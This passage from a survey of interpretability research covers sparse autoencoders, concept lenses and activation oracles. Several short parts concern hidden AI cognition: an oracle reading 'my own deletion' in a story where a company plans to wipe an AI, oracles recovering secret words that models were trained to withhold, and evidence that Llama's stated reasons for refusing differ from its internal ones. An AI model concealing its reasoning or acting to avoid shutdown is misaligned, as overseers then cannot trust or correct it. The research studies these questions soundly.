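A similar test with the term "hallucinations", meaning made-up answers, was less impressive. Telling the model not to generate hallucinations, using the new token instead of the word, reduced made-up answers from 29% to 22%. Correct answers also fell, from 25% to 18%, because the model declined to answer more often. The token seems to have made the model more cautious without making it better at identifying its wrong answers.

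Sastre and Rosá's comparison of two towers bears more directly on whether training finds a concept or creates one. They trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a long article about the "Austral Tower", an invented landmark in Montevideo. With the first token, the model answered factual questions accurately and could make analogies. With the second, it identified the subject as a famous tower in Montevideo but often made up the names, dates and height.

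The Eiffel Tower token apparently gave the model access to knowledge it already had. The model had no such knowledge of the Austral Tower, and the new embedding supplied only a general theme. With other concepts too, if a short training signal leads a model to produce accurate details that the signal didn't contain, the model probably had the concept already.

If a trained vector performs well on its training material, that doesn't show that the model already represented the concept. Sastre and Rosá describe earlier experiments in which researchers trained a single embedding until a frozen model reproduced a long text word for word. Training can produce behavior this specific even if the model had no concept of the text beforehand.

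### What did grandmasters learn from AlphaZero?

AlphaZero, which is not a language model, learned chess by playing against itself without studying human games, so its concepts need not be limited to those that chess players have named. Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared its internal activity along the continuations it preferred with that along worse ones, and searched for directions in the activity that separated the two. Each direction was a candidate concept, such as a kind of plan, even if nobody could say what the plan was.

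They then filtered the candidates for novelty and teachability. To test novelty, they checked whether they could rebuild a direction more accurately from AlphaZero's activity on its own games than from its activity on human games. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions chosen using the concept. They kept the concept if the weaker version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions that involved it.

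Finally, four top grandmasters tried to solve positions chosen for the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in some of the positions, then attempted new ones, and all four improved. They had no definitions of the concepts, so whatever they learned came from the examples. Some of AlphaZero's plans went against the usual principles of chess.

A test with four players is modest evidence, and practice on such unusual positions may explain part of their improvement. The teachability test is stronger evidence that the concepts were real, because positions selected using an arbitrary direction should not teach a student anything that carries over to new positions. The directions were fitted to AlphaZero's existing activity, and the student learned from AlphaZero's choice of moves, so the researchers probably found concepts that the network already had.

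Language models might have fewer concepts of this kind. They learn mostly from text that people wrote, so human concepts are useful to them from the start. But the chess study shows that a network can develop useful concepts that have no human names, and that people can sometimes learn them.

The study by Schut and colleagues also differs from the others in how it found its candidates. Todd and colleagues tested about 40 operations that they had thought of themselves, and persona vectors start from a trait that someone has described, so the number of concepts found in these ways depends on the length of the researcher's list. Schut and colleagues used their method to generate candidates, but the number that passed their filters depended on how strict the filters were. If researchers could draw a random sample of all the operations a language model might need, the share with working vectors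 would help to estimate a total, but nobody has a complete list to draw from.

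## What do the millions of features found by sparse autoencoders tell us?

Sparse autoencoders provide some of the best evidence that language models represent ideas that take a phrase to describe, such as "there is an error in this code" or "this person wants to be left alone". They also produce the largest numbers in the field, up to tens of millions of latents for one layer of one model. These numbers are not counts of concepts, because researchers choose the number of latents before training, and a single concept may correspond to many latents or none.

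A sparse autoencoder builds its list of features from a model's activity on ordinary text. Researchers don't have to think of each feature in advance, which the methods for finding operations and character traits require.

### How does a sparse autoencoder work?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild a larger model's activations from a dictionary of latents. Each latent has its own direction. Given a vector *x* from the residual stream, the SAE first calculates how active each latent is:

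*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or active to some degree. The SAE then adds up the latents' directions *d*ᵢ, each multiplied by its activity, to get an approximation of *x*:

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

Training adjusts *w*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If every direction has length 1, the aim is to make this sum as small as possible across many vectors:

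‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which keeps most latents at zero for any given vector. Researchers set λ to decide how much accuracy to give up for fewer active latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used a more direct rule, TopK, which keeps the *k* most active latents and sets the rest to zero.

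Researchers have to fix the number of latents before training, because each one needs its own *w*, *b* and *d*. A dictionary with a million latents therefore doesn't show that the model has a million features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every vector perfectly with one active latent, by having a latent for every possible vector. We would learn nothing from it about how the model works.

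### How large have the dictionaries become?

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a feature as dead if it never activated over 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Latents still in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
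| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one, but only about four times as many in use. The training method is a more likely cause than the model running out of features, because Gao and colleagues at OpenAI later trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 in which only 7% were dead, or unused. In their tests, up to 90% could die without precautions. They prevented most of these deaths by starting each latent with matching directions for reading and writing, and by training dead latents to rebuild what the active ones missed.

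Newer releases cover more of each model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) is a set of open tools for the Gemma 3 models. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes its coverage of layers and sub-layers in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. DeepMind trained over a trillion parameters to produce it, according to Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2*.

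Adding up the latents in a release like this would overcount features, because many of them would recur from layer to layer. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 24,576 latents in each of 12 layers, or 294,912 in total. Beyond the first few layers, about 60–70% of latents had a close match in the next layer. A concept that persists through ten layers could therefore be counted ten times.

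### How common must a concept be to get its own latent?

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in their largest dictionary. To look for a concept, they gave the model a short phrase naming it and took the five latents most active on the last token. A language model described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

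They then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Concepts that appeared often in the training text usually had their own latents, while rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of getting a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. With 12 million latents in use, that is somewhat below one appearance in 12 million tokens.

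The researchers expect that finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, for example, would take a dictionary with about a billion latents in use, over 80 times as many as their largest dictionary had. They think they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied.

This is the closest that work on SAEs has come to showing how many concepts remain undiscovered. It also implies that richer concepts need larger dictionaries, because each added detail makes an idea rarer. A latent for "test" should appear in a much smaller dictionary than one for "the writer suspects that this is a test". An operation that a model performs constantly, such as working out what a sentence means, should get a latent in even a modest dictionary.

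But we can't tell from the relationship between frequency and dictionary size where the list of concepts ends. Templeton and colleagues suggest that it may reflect Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as common as the first. The millionth concept would then be a tenth as common as the hundred-thousandth, and the list would have no obvious end.

A concept may also be part of the dictionary's description of the model without having its own latent. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Similar combinations could represent some of the missing boroughs. The researchers trained the SAEs on text similar to Sonnet's training data, so they couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency affected what Sonnet learned or only what the SAEs picked up.

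### Which latents represent abstract ideas?

One latent in the million-latent dictionary for Sonnet responds to errors in computer code. It responded to a misspelling of the variable "right" as "rihgt" in a Python function and to similar mistakes in C and Scheme code, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero, invalid inputs and attempts to store data beyond the end of an array. These errors have few words in common, so a latent for particular tokens could not explain the pattern.

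Templeton and colleagues also changed how active this latent was. When they raised its activity while Sonnet read a correct program, the model made up an error message. When they lowered it on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the mistake. With one version of the prompt, it also rewrote the code correctly, although this result was sensitive to the exact wording. The researchers don't claim that this latent covers every type of error, and they suspect Sonnet has many other error latents.

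Another latent responds to functions that add numbers. It was active on a function's name when the function added, but not on the same name when the function multiplied. It was also active when one function called another that did the adding. When the researchers increased its activity while Sonnet read a function that multiplied 1 by 2, Sonnet answered 3, the sum of the two numbers. This latent resembles the function vectors that other researchers have extracted from prompts, but the SAE found it without anyone choosing addition as a target.

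Some latents represent ideas that are harder to name. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage to complete in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The two latents that most increased the probability of "sad" compared with "happy" were one for people expressing a need to be alone and one for sadness. Removing either lowered that probability, so both contributed to the answer. The first is a good example of a concept beyond a single token, since it takes a short phrase to describe and the model uses it to infer how John feels.

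Other latents have even richer descriptions. One responds to insincere replies such as "I'm fine", and another to fictional characters who realise they are in a story. The evidence for these is weaker, because it consists mainly of labels that a language model wrote after reading text that activated the latents.

### Can we trust the labels?

Labels can make a latent seem more precise than it is. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the Claude study, argues that most of the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent's activity is unrelated to the bridge. Researchers named the latent after the text that activated it most strongly, but a latent can also be weakly active on a lot of other text.

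Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that latents are less specific when weakly active. The bridge latent, for example, responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. They argue that strong activations affect the model's behaviour most, and report that a language model consistently judged those to match the labels. This is evidence that the labels describe the latents' main effects, but it doesn't show whether the weak activity is noise, a related concept or part of a broader concept that the label misses.

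A label that is too broad can also get a high automated score. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activates on "stop" at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored highly under an earlier test because it covered every case where the latent was active, even though it also covered many where the latent was inactive. This label mistakes a concept that depends on two words for one with a single-token name.

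### Why can one concept become many latents?

In larger dictionaries, a latent for a broad idea often splits into several narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. This effect, called feature splitting, might reveal finer distinctions that Sonnet makes. But it also means we can't tell by counting latents whether Sonnet has one concept of San Francisco or eleven.

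The penalty on activity can also favour latents that combine concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary may have six latents, one for each colour and shape. A larger dictionary may have nine, including one for "blue square".

Suppose a model represents a blue square by adding two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "blue" and one for "square". Two separate latents, each with an activity of 1, give a penalty of 2λ. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions reaches the same point with an activity of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the combined latent whenever the dictionary has room for it. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the dictionary could grow from 200 latents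 to 10,000 even if the model had learned nothing about particular combinations.

To find out what larger SAEs add, Leask and colleagues moved latents between SAEs of different sizes. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. If adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, the latent represented something the smaller SAE had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE probably already represented the same thing, so the reconstruction now included it twice.

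Larger dictionaries divide and combine the features that smaller ones contain, but they also add new ones. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of these responded to "make sure", a two-word expression that the smaller dictionary had missed.

### Is the Einstein latent made of simpler parts?

Leask and colleagues then trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE's latents. The new dictionary had 2,304 items, called meta-latents, and rebuilt each of the 49,152 original directions from about four of them on average. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

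Given descriptions of the meta-latents that make up a latent, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2, which supports the idea that larger dictionaries often contain combinations of items from smaller ones.

However, the parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the original directions. The rest could be noise or something specific to Einstein. GPT-2 might need such a component to connect him with relativity, because many famous German scientists had nothing to do with it. Removing the parts and checking what is left, as suggested for "red square", could help settle this. The number of parts is also no more fundamental than the number of latents, since it depends on the size and sparsity the researchers chose for the second SAE.

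The part for words starting with E may be a sign of another problem, feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. A dictionary might have one latent for words starting with E and another for "elephant". Since "elephant" always starts with E, training can reduce the penalty by adding the letter's direction to the "elephant" latent and leaving the general latent off for that word. A researcher might then conclude that the model doesn't register the first letter of "elephant", even though the "elephant" latent now contains that information.

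Splitting and combination can produce more latents than there are concepts. Absorption doesn't change the number of latents, but it makes a general concept harder to recognise because its latent fails to activate on some examples of the concept. This is a particular problem for abstract concepts, which are general by definition.

Leask and colleagues doubt that any dictionary size will produce a unique and complete set of basic features, and they are unsure whether such a set exists. They recommend choosing a size that suits the task. For example, a single latent for Einstein may help find passages about him, while separate latents for "scientist" and "Germany" may be better for studying how the model answers a question about where he was born.

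### How many latents does a circle need?

A latent represents a single direction, but a model can arrange related things in a circle or on a surface. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found circles for days of the week, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small, and for days of the week and months in Mistral 7B.

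To distinguish real two-dimensional features from pairs of ordinary ones, the researchers checked whether any rotation of the axes could split a feature into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for instance, could be two independent features, while dog breeds could be features that never occur together. The circles were among the patterns hardest to split in either way.

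Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used these circles to add days and months, for example to calculate which day comes two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues changed the circular representations in both models and concluded that the basic unit in these calculations was the circle rather than a set of separate directions.

An SAE could describe any point on a circle with a few latents that point along the circle's axes, but it would usually need two of them to be active at once. The penalty on activity is lower when the SAE uses one latent that points almost exactly at the right place, so the dictionary tends to learn many latents that point to different parts of the circle.

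For example, suppose a model uses every point on a circle and an SAE's latents are evenly spaced around it. With 10 latents, every point is within 18 degrees of a latent, so reconstructing a point from its nearest latent loses at most sin²(18°), or 9.5%, of its squared length. With 100 latents, the loss is at most 0.1%. The extra 90 latents make the reconstruction more accurate, but they describe the same circle.

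Engels and colleagues found their circles by reversing this effect. They grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations using one group at a time, and checked the results for shapes. Counting groups instead of latents would avoid counting a circle dozens of times, but it would require deciding how similar two latents must be to belong together.

### How much do the dictionaries miss?

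The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. As with the J-space, the share of variance doesn't measure how much the model depends on the rest.

Gao and colleagues therefore measured how much GPT-4's predictions worsened when they replaced the original vectors with those rebuilt by their 16-million-latent SAE. The predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, but that measure compares the damage with the effect of replacing the whole vector with zeros, which harms predictions so much that even a poor SAE can get a high score.

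A larger dictionary would reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues' formula relating error to dictionary size fitted the data much better when it included some error that would remain however many latents they added. They suggest that some of this error could be unstructured noise and some could be structure of another kind. If some of a model's concepts take a form that a short list of directions can't capture, no dictionary of this type will include them.

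### Do dictionaries for random models look just as good?

In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The latents scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as latents from trained models. A good score on these tests is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a concept.

This result is understandable because even a random network gives different tokens different vectors. An SAE trained on such a network can find a latent that responds to "Tuesday", and a language model can easily describe that latent. The tests check whether a short description predicts when a latent is active, and descriptions of single tokens do this well.

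Defenders of SAEs can point to results other than these scores. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on text, but several latents also responded to relevant images. We would not expect this if the SAE had only memorised patterns of words. Changing the latent for code errors also altered Sonnet's behaviour in a way that depends on knowledge of how programs work, which a random network lacks.

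The latents also didn't just copy the model's individual neurons. For 82% of the latents the researchers compared in their million-latent dictionary, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. In a few case studies, they took the examples that had led them to a latent and used them to build a direction by subtraction, as others have done for character traits. They couldn't interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected. This was a hard test for subtraction because each direction had only a few examples, but it shows that an SAE can find something useful where a quick comparison can't.

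These replies defend SAEs as a way of finding concepts, most strongly for latents that researchers have tested one at a time. They give no reason to trust the total number of latents as a count of concepts. DeepMind's researchers still release SAEs, but write in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that they have deprioritised fundamental research on them.

### How many latents only track a single token?

If most latents responded to a single word, we would learn little about concepts beyond tokens, even from a dictionary of millions. Cho and colleagues searched 3.9 million latents from six models for such single-word latents. For each latent, they took the 20 tokens that activated it most. The latent counted only if at least 60% of those tokens were forms of the same word, the strongest activation exceeded the next by a clear margin, and the token started a new word.

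Only 364 latents in GPT-2 Small met all these conditions. Cho and colleagues report this as 1.48%, but they divide a count from all 12 layers by the number of latents in one layer. The share of all 294,912 latents is about 0.12%. On their measure, the figure was 0.47% for Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B, so the shares of all latents in those models would be even smaller.

These figures probably understate how many latents track tokens. For our purposes, a latent for "ing" is as closely tied to a token as one for "cat". When the researchers also allowed pieces of words, the number in GPT-2 Small rose from 364 to 4,227, or about 1.4% of the total. With looser limits on the other two conditions, it rose to 7,171, or 2.4%. A latent that responded equally strongly to "cat" and "Cat" could also fail the test, because neither activation would exceed the other by the required margin.

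About 91% of the 364 latents were in GPT-2 Small's first layer, where a vector still mostly represents the current token. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 come from much later in those models, so we expect a smaller share of their latents to track one token.

But a latent that doesn't track a single token isn't necessarily abstract. It might respond to a group of similar words, to the second item in a list or to a comma after a name. Most of the latents that Anthropic's researchers found outside the J-space were also low-level. So the 97% or more of latents that fail the single-token test can't all count as abstract concepts.

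### Does the model need these latents?

Cho and colleagues also tested whether removing single-token latents made the model less likely to predict the corresponding token. They selected latents whose directions closely matched a token's entry in the model's embedding table, and compared the effect of removing them with that of removing other latents of similar strength. Removing the single-token latents lowered the token's score significantly more in 178 of 208 combinations of model, dictionary type and layer.

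The damage from removing a latent depended on the dictionary. With DeepMind's dictionaries for Gemma-2 models, the token's rank in a logit-lens readout of the same layer stayed within twice its original value for 62–71% of latents. With another group's dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, the figure was 96–98%. Other latents may have supplied the same information, in which case the dictionary had several latents for one word. The models also differed, so the dictionaries may not account for the whole difference. But when the researchers compared two types of dictionary on the same Gemma models, matching latents by token, one type still had larger effects on later layers.

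Many other latents don't correspond to any clear set of tokens. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the logit lens could identify what activates a latent and what the latent makes the model say. The logit lens scored below 13% on GPT-2 Small and below 8% on two Gemma 3 models. When the researchers also traced each latent's effects through later parts of the model, as the J-lens does, some of the latents that had been unreadable produced coherent lists of tokens. The logit lens had failed to read those latents, so its failures alone don't show that a latent is a concept without a name.

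Researchers have also modified SAEs so that fewer latents track tokens. A tokenized SAE has a separate lookup table for the current token, so its latents don't have to represent that token. A temporal SAE is trained to keep some latents active across neighbouring tokens, as we would expect of a latent that represents a topic or a speaker's mood. Both designs should make abstract concepts easier to find, but researchers still choose how many latents the SAE has.

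To better estimate the share of latents that are abstract, researchers could randomly sample latents from a large dictionary and test each one for invariance and for its effect on what the model writes. They would also need to group latents that represent the same thing, since eleven latents for San Francisco might all pass both tests.

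## What do methods that read out whole phrases find?

Methods that read out whole phrases have found ideas in language models' activations that a list of tokens could show only indirectly, such as "photosynthesis", "delete keys while iterating" and the suspicion that a conversation is a test. In some cases, researchers have changed a model's answers by changing the direction in its activations that matches the idea. But the wording always comes partly from a list, a prompt or a second language model that writes fluent English, so we can't count a model's concepts by counting the phrases.

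### How does the template lens find a phrase?

Gurnee and colleagues get around the J-lens's single-token limit by building directions from text that leads up to a word or phrase. They describe the method in an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

For "New Zealand", they would ask Claude to write passages on varied topics that never mention the country and stop just before its name would naturally appear. They would then run the model under study on these passages and average its activations at the last position. The researchers did this for about 12,700 common words and calculated a direction for each, called its template:

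*t* = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ (*μ*(phrase) − *μ*)

Here *μ*(phrase) is the average for one phrase and *μ* is the average over all passages. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much activations vary in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions that vary a lot anyway.

As an invented example, suppose the "New Zealand" passages differ from the average by 2 along a direction for travel writing and by 1 along a direction for the South Pacific. If the variance is 16 for travel writing and 1 for the South Pacific, the weights are 2/16 = 0.125 and 1/1 = 1. The South Pacific direction gets eight times the weight because activations usually vary much less along it, which makes the difference more distinctive. The term λ*I* keeps the weights from becoming huge in directions where activations barely vary.

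The template should resemble the direction that a J-lens for phrases would give. If activations followed a bell curve, a result called Stein's lemma would guarantee that:

average of ∂*g*/∂*h* = Σ⁻¹ × average of *g*(*h*)(*h* − *μ*)

Here *g*(*h*) is the probability that the model outputs the phrase next. Like the J-lens, the left side measures how much a small change in the activation affects that probability. If *g* is close to 1 on the phrase's own passages and close to 0 on all others, the right side points in the same direction as *t*, apart from the effect of λ. Real activations don't follow a bell curve, so the resemblance is approximate.

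Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by asking it for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. When they swapped the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven", the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". The opposite swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens vectors of "tch" and "beeth" produced neither change.

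This adds to the evidence from words split over several tokens, where models formed a single vector after reading a name. Here the model identified Tchaikovsky from two ballets without reading his name, and its representation of him still lay partly along a single direction that the model then used.

The researchers then tested both lenses on 126 two-step questions whose unspoken intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts but much worse on longer ones, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. The same pattern appeared in 112 swaps, 59 of which involved concepts with more than one token.

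Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips to the final answer in early layers. A few words appeared near the top of many readouts for no clear reason, so the researchers removed them. At the last layer, the model's next word was among the top ten only 67% of the time, even when the researchers counted only words on the list.

### Does it work on another model?

An individual tried the method on Qwen3.6-27B in August 2026 and published the results, without peer review, as *Template lens*. The test used 12 words and names, with 52 passages each to fit the templates and 12 to test them. These are the results at layer 60:

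| Tokens in the name | Names tested | Template lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

The two columns measure different things. The template lens only had to rank the right name first out of 12, which happens by chance 8% of the time. The J-lens had to rank the name's first token among the top ten of 248,320. The gap at four tokens also depends on just two names, "Tchaikovsky" and "eavesdropping", so the downward trend is more informative than the zero.

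Identifying a word became harder when the same person built templates for 175 words, many related to deception. The right word ranked first on 31% of new passages, compared with 0.6% by chance. The template lens usually distinguished families of words but confused near-synonyms, so the near-perfect scores for 12 names probably wouldn't hold for a realistic vocabulary.

The templates for single-token words had a median cosine similarity of 0.115 with the corresponding J-lens directions. This is about eight times what we would expect from random vectors with the same number of dimensions, but it still corresponds to an angle of 83 degrees, so the two methods find related but different directions.

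A cruder form of steering gave mixed results. Pushing from Tchaikovsky towards Beethoven changed the answer about the composer's country of birth from Russia to Germany or Austria, but pushing the other way didn't change it. Pushing from "fire" to "mirror", which should have been irrelevant to the question, also disrupted the text.

### Where can the candidate phrases come from?

Someone has to choose the template lens's phrases in advance, and even Blank's public list for Qwen can't cover every idea that takes four or five words to express. That list is in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, which is also an unreviewed release.

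Gong and colleagues generate candidate phrases from the J-lens's fragments instead of using a fixed list. If "black" ranks highly, their Concept Lens prompts the model to complete it in the context of the original text, which might produce "black hole". It then inserts each candidate into a fixed prompt, which contains an instruction to remember the concept followed by "The capital of France is Paris." The activations over that unrelated sentence give a vector for the candidate, and the method ranks candidates by how well their vectors match the original activation.

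The researchers tested this method on 2,400 prompts that only hinted at a multi-token concept, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The right phrase was among the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when the clues came from the J-lens and 54.5% when they came from the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the list of candidates, it reached the top ten for 80.2–98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. Most failures therefore happened because the method never proposed the right phrase.

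Even if a direction matches an activation very well, nobody will find it if no token suggests how its description begins. This can happen with concepts that have no obvious name. Also, a good match shows only that the activation resembles what the model produces when told to think of the phrase. The model may have built that pattern from the phrase's words a moment earlier.

### Do 1.6 million phrase directions mean 1.6 million concepts?

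The largest collection of phrase directions, *thinkies v3*, has 1,583,873 directions for phrases such as "Austrian school of economics", "automated theorem proving" and "abatement of debts and legacies". All but 3,428 of the labels have more than one word. An individual released the collection, again without peer review.

Each direction comes from layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B. The model was instructed, in 16 versions of the prompt, to focus on the phrase while writing a neutral sentence, and its activations were averaged over that sentence. Subtracting the average for phrases in general was essential, because about 93% of each raw activation was the same for every phrase.

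The creator kept a phrase only if the averages from the two halves of the instructions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.65. The creator then removed 27,366 of the remaining phrases (1.70%) as duplicates because they had almost the same direction as another phrase (a cosine similarity above 0.95).

The creator put every phrase into the prompt, so Qwen could have combined the words on the spot. The result therefore doesn't show that Qwen has a separate concept for nearly every phrase. Suppose Qwen represents "red square" by adding perpendicular vectors of equal length for "red" and "square", and represents "red circle" in the same way. The two sums would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so the duplicate filter would keep both. About 1,260 first words and 1,260 second words would produce 1.6 million such sums, even if Qwen stored no concept for any of the pairs.

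The agreement between instructions doesn't rule this out either, because combinations can be as consistent as stored concepts. *thinkies v3* warns that the score doesn't show whether a vector's label matches its meaning.

One of its examples, "cycle stealing", looks like a combination. The term refers to a device briefly taking over a computer's memory from the processor, and has nothing to do with crime. The English tokens that best account for its direction include "CPU" and "computational", but also "security", "exploiting" and "stealth". The ordinary meaning of "stealing" seems to have contributed to the direction, although Qwen may also know the technical meaning.

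The neighbours of a direction may be more informative than the total. The phrases closest to "euthanizing a puppy" mostly describe violence against defenceless victims of many kinds. Perhaps Qwen has a general concept of harming something that can't defend itself, which would be rich but have no single-word name. Or the phrases may be close together because they share simpler parts, such as violence, weakness and pity.

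To find out whether Qwen uses such a direction when processing ordinary text, researchers could look for it in stories that show a defenceless victim without using any of the label's words. That would combine this collection's size with the template lens's main strength, which is that the phrase never appears in the text.

### Can a model write the phrases itself?

The oracle lens in *Verbalizable Representations* finds phrases without a preset list. The researchers first trained a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 to turn any phrase into its template direction. They then kept that copy fixed and trained another, the oracle, to propose phrases for an activation. Training rewarded the oracle when a sum of its phrases' directions, with no negative weights, came close to the original activation. On new text, these sums explained an average of 31% of the variance, measured after the same rescaling by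 Σ that templates use.

Some of its phrases are much more specific than a list of tokens. For faulty code, it returned "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed", which name both the mistake and the error it causes. When a user described taking too much of a painkiller, the readout at the start of the user's next message, before Claude had replied, included a phrase about a toxic dose.

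At most positions, the phrases only predicted the coming text, but at full stops, line breaks and other separators, they were often comments on the situation. In a story where a company planned to wipe an AI system, the oracle wrote "This would be equivalent to my own deletion" at an email's timestamp. When Claude continued the text from the same place, it wrote only an ordinary continuation, such as "2 hours ago".

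The training didn't treat separators differently, so the researchers think the difference comes from the activations. Nanda's group also found Qwen's interpretative meta-tokens mostly on punctuation and line breaks. Finding the same pattern with a different method and model makes it more likely that models sum up the situation at these points.

*Oracle Lens*, an individual's unreviewed version for Qwen3.6-27B, is less accurate. Its main model explained 0.183 of the variance, about 38% of the 0.483 explained by the method that supplied its training labels. That method sets the ceiling for this number of phrases, and it still leaves about half of the variance unexplained. Doubling the training labels from 100,000 to 200,000 didn't improve the result (0.179).

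### What can we learn by asking questions about an activation?

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An activation oracle is a lightly modified copy of the model under study. It receives activations in place of some input tokens, along with a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The researchers trained it on about a million examples, which covered hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and guessing the words before or after an activation.

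An oracle could do well on such tasks just by recovering the original text and reasoning about it, so the researchers tested it on information the text didn't contain. They used 20 models that others had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

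In another test, they trained models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle activations from only a person's name. For the openly available models, it correctly answered about 14% of questions about details such as favourite foods, compared with 5% for an oracle without this training. These scores are low, but the oracle couldn't have found the answers in the text.

When we ask an oracle a question, we also tell it what to look for. If we ask whether a model thinks the user is Russian, a fluent oracle can give a plausible answer without finding any such belief. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracle often answers with little basis. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) cites a finding that about half of free-text answers are too generic to check. Oracles can also fail to report a concept that an activation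 contains, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots for specific concepts.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes the answers easier to check. An encoder reduces each activation of Llama-3.1-8B to the 16 most active items in a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder then answers questions using only those items. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select items to suit a particular answer.

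The researchers can then compare an answer with the items behind it. For example, Llama often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, which would be right if these were dates, since September 11 comes after September 9. When the researchers asked the decoder which non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, it mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and items related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects such mistakes, which is good reason to believe the decoder's answer.

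The decoder also produced a more surprising result, but the evidence for it is weaker. Llama usually explains its refusals of harmful requests by citing the user's safety, but about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. For 48 of 50 requests, one of the most active items had a description that mentioned legal contexts. But that description also covered full stops and references to future events, so the item could have been active for other reasons. The evidence would be stronger if the item were rarely active on harmless requests.

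Huang and colleagues also added directions for 58 known concepts to Llama's activations. Their decoder named the added concept more often than Llama itself did when asked what it was thinking about. But an ordinary sparse autoencoder's items matched the added concepts better than their encoder's items did. So the new method is better at answering questions, but not necessarily at dividing activations into concepts.

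### How does a natural language autoencoder work?

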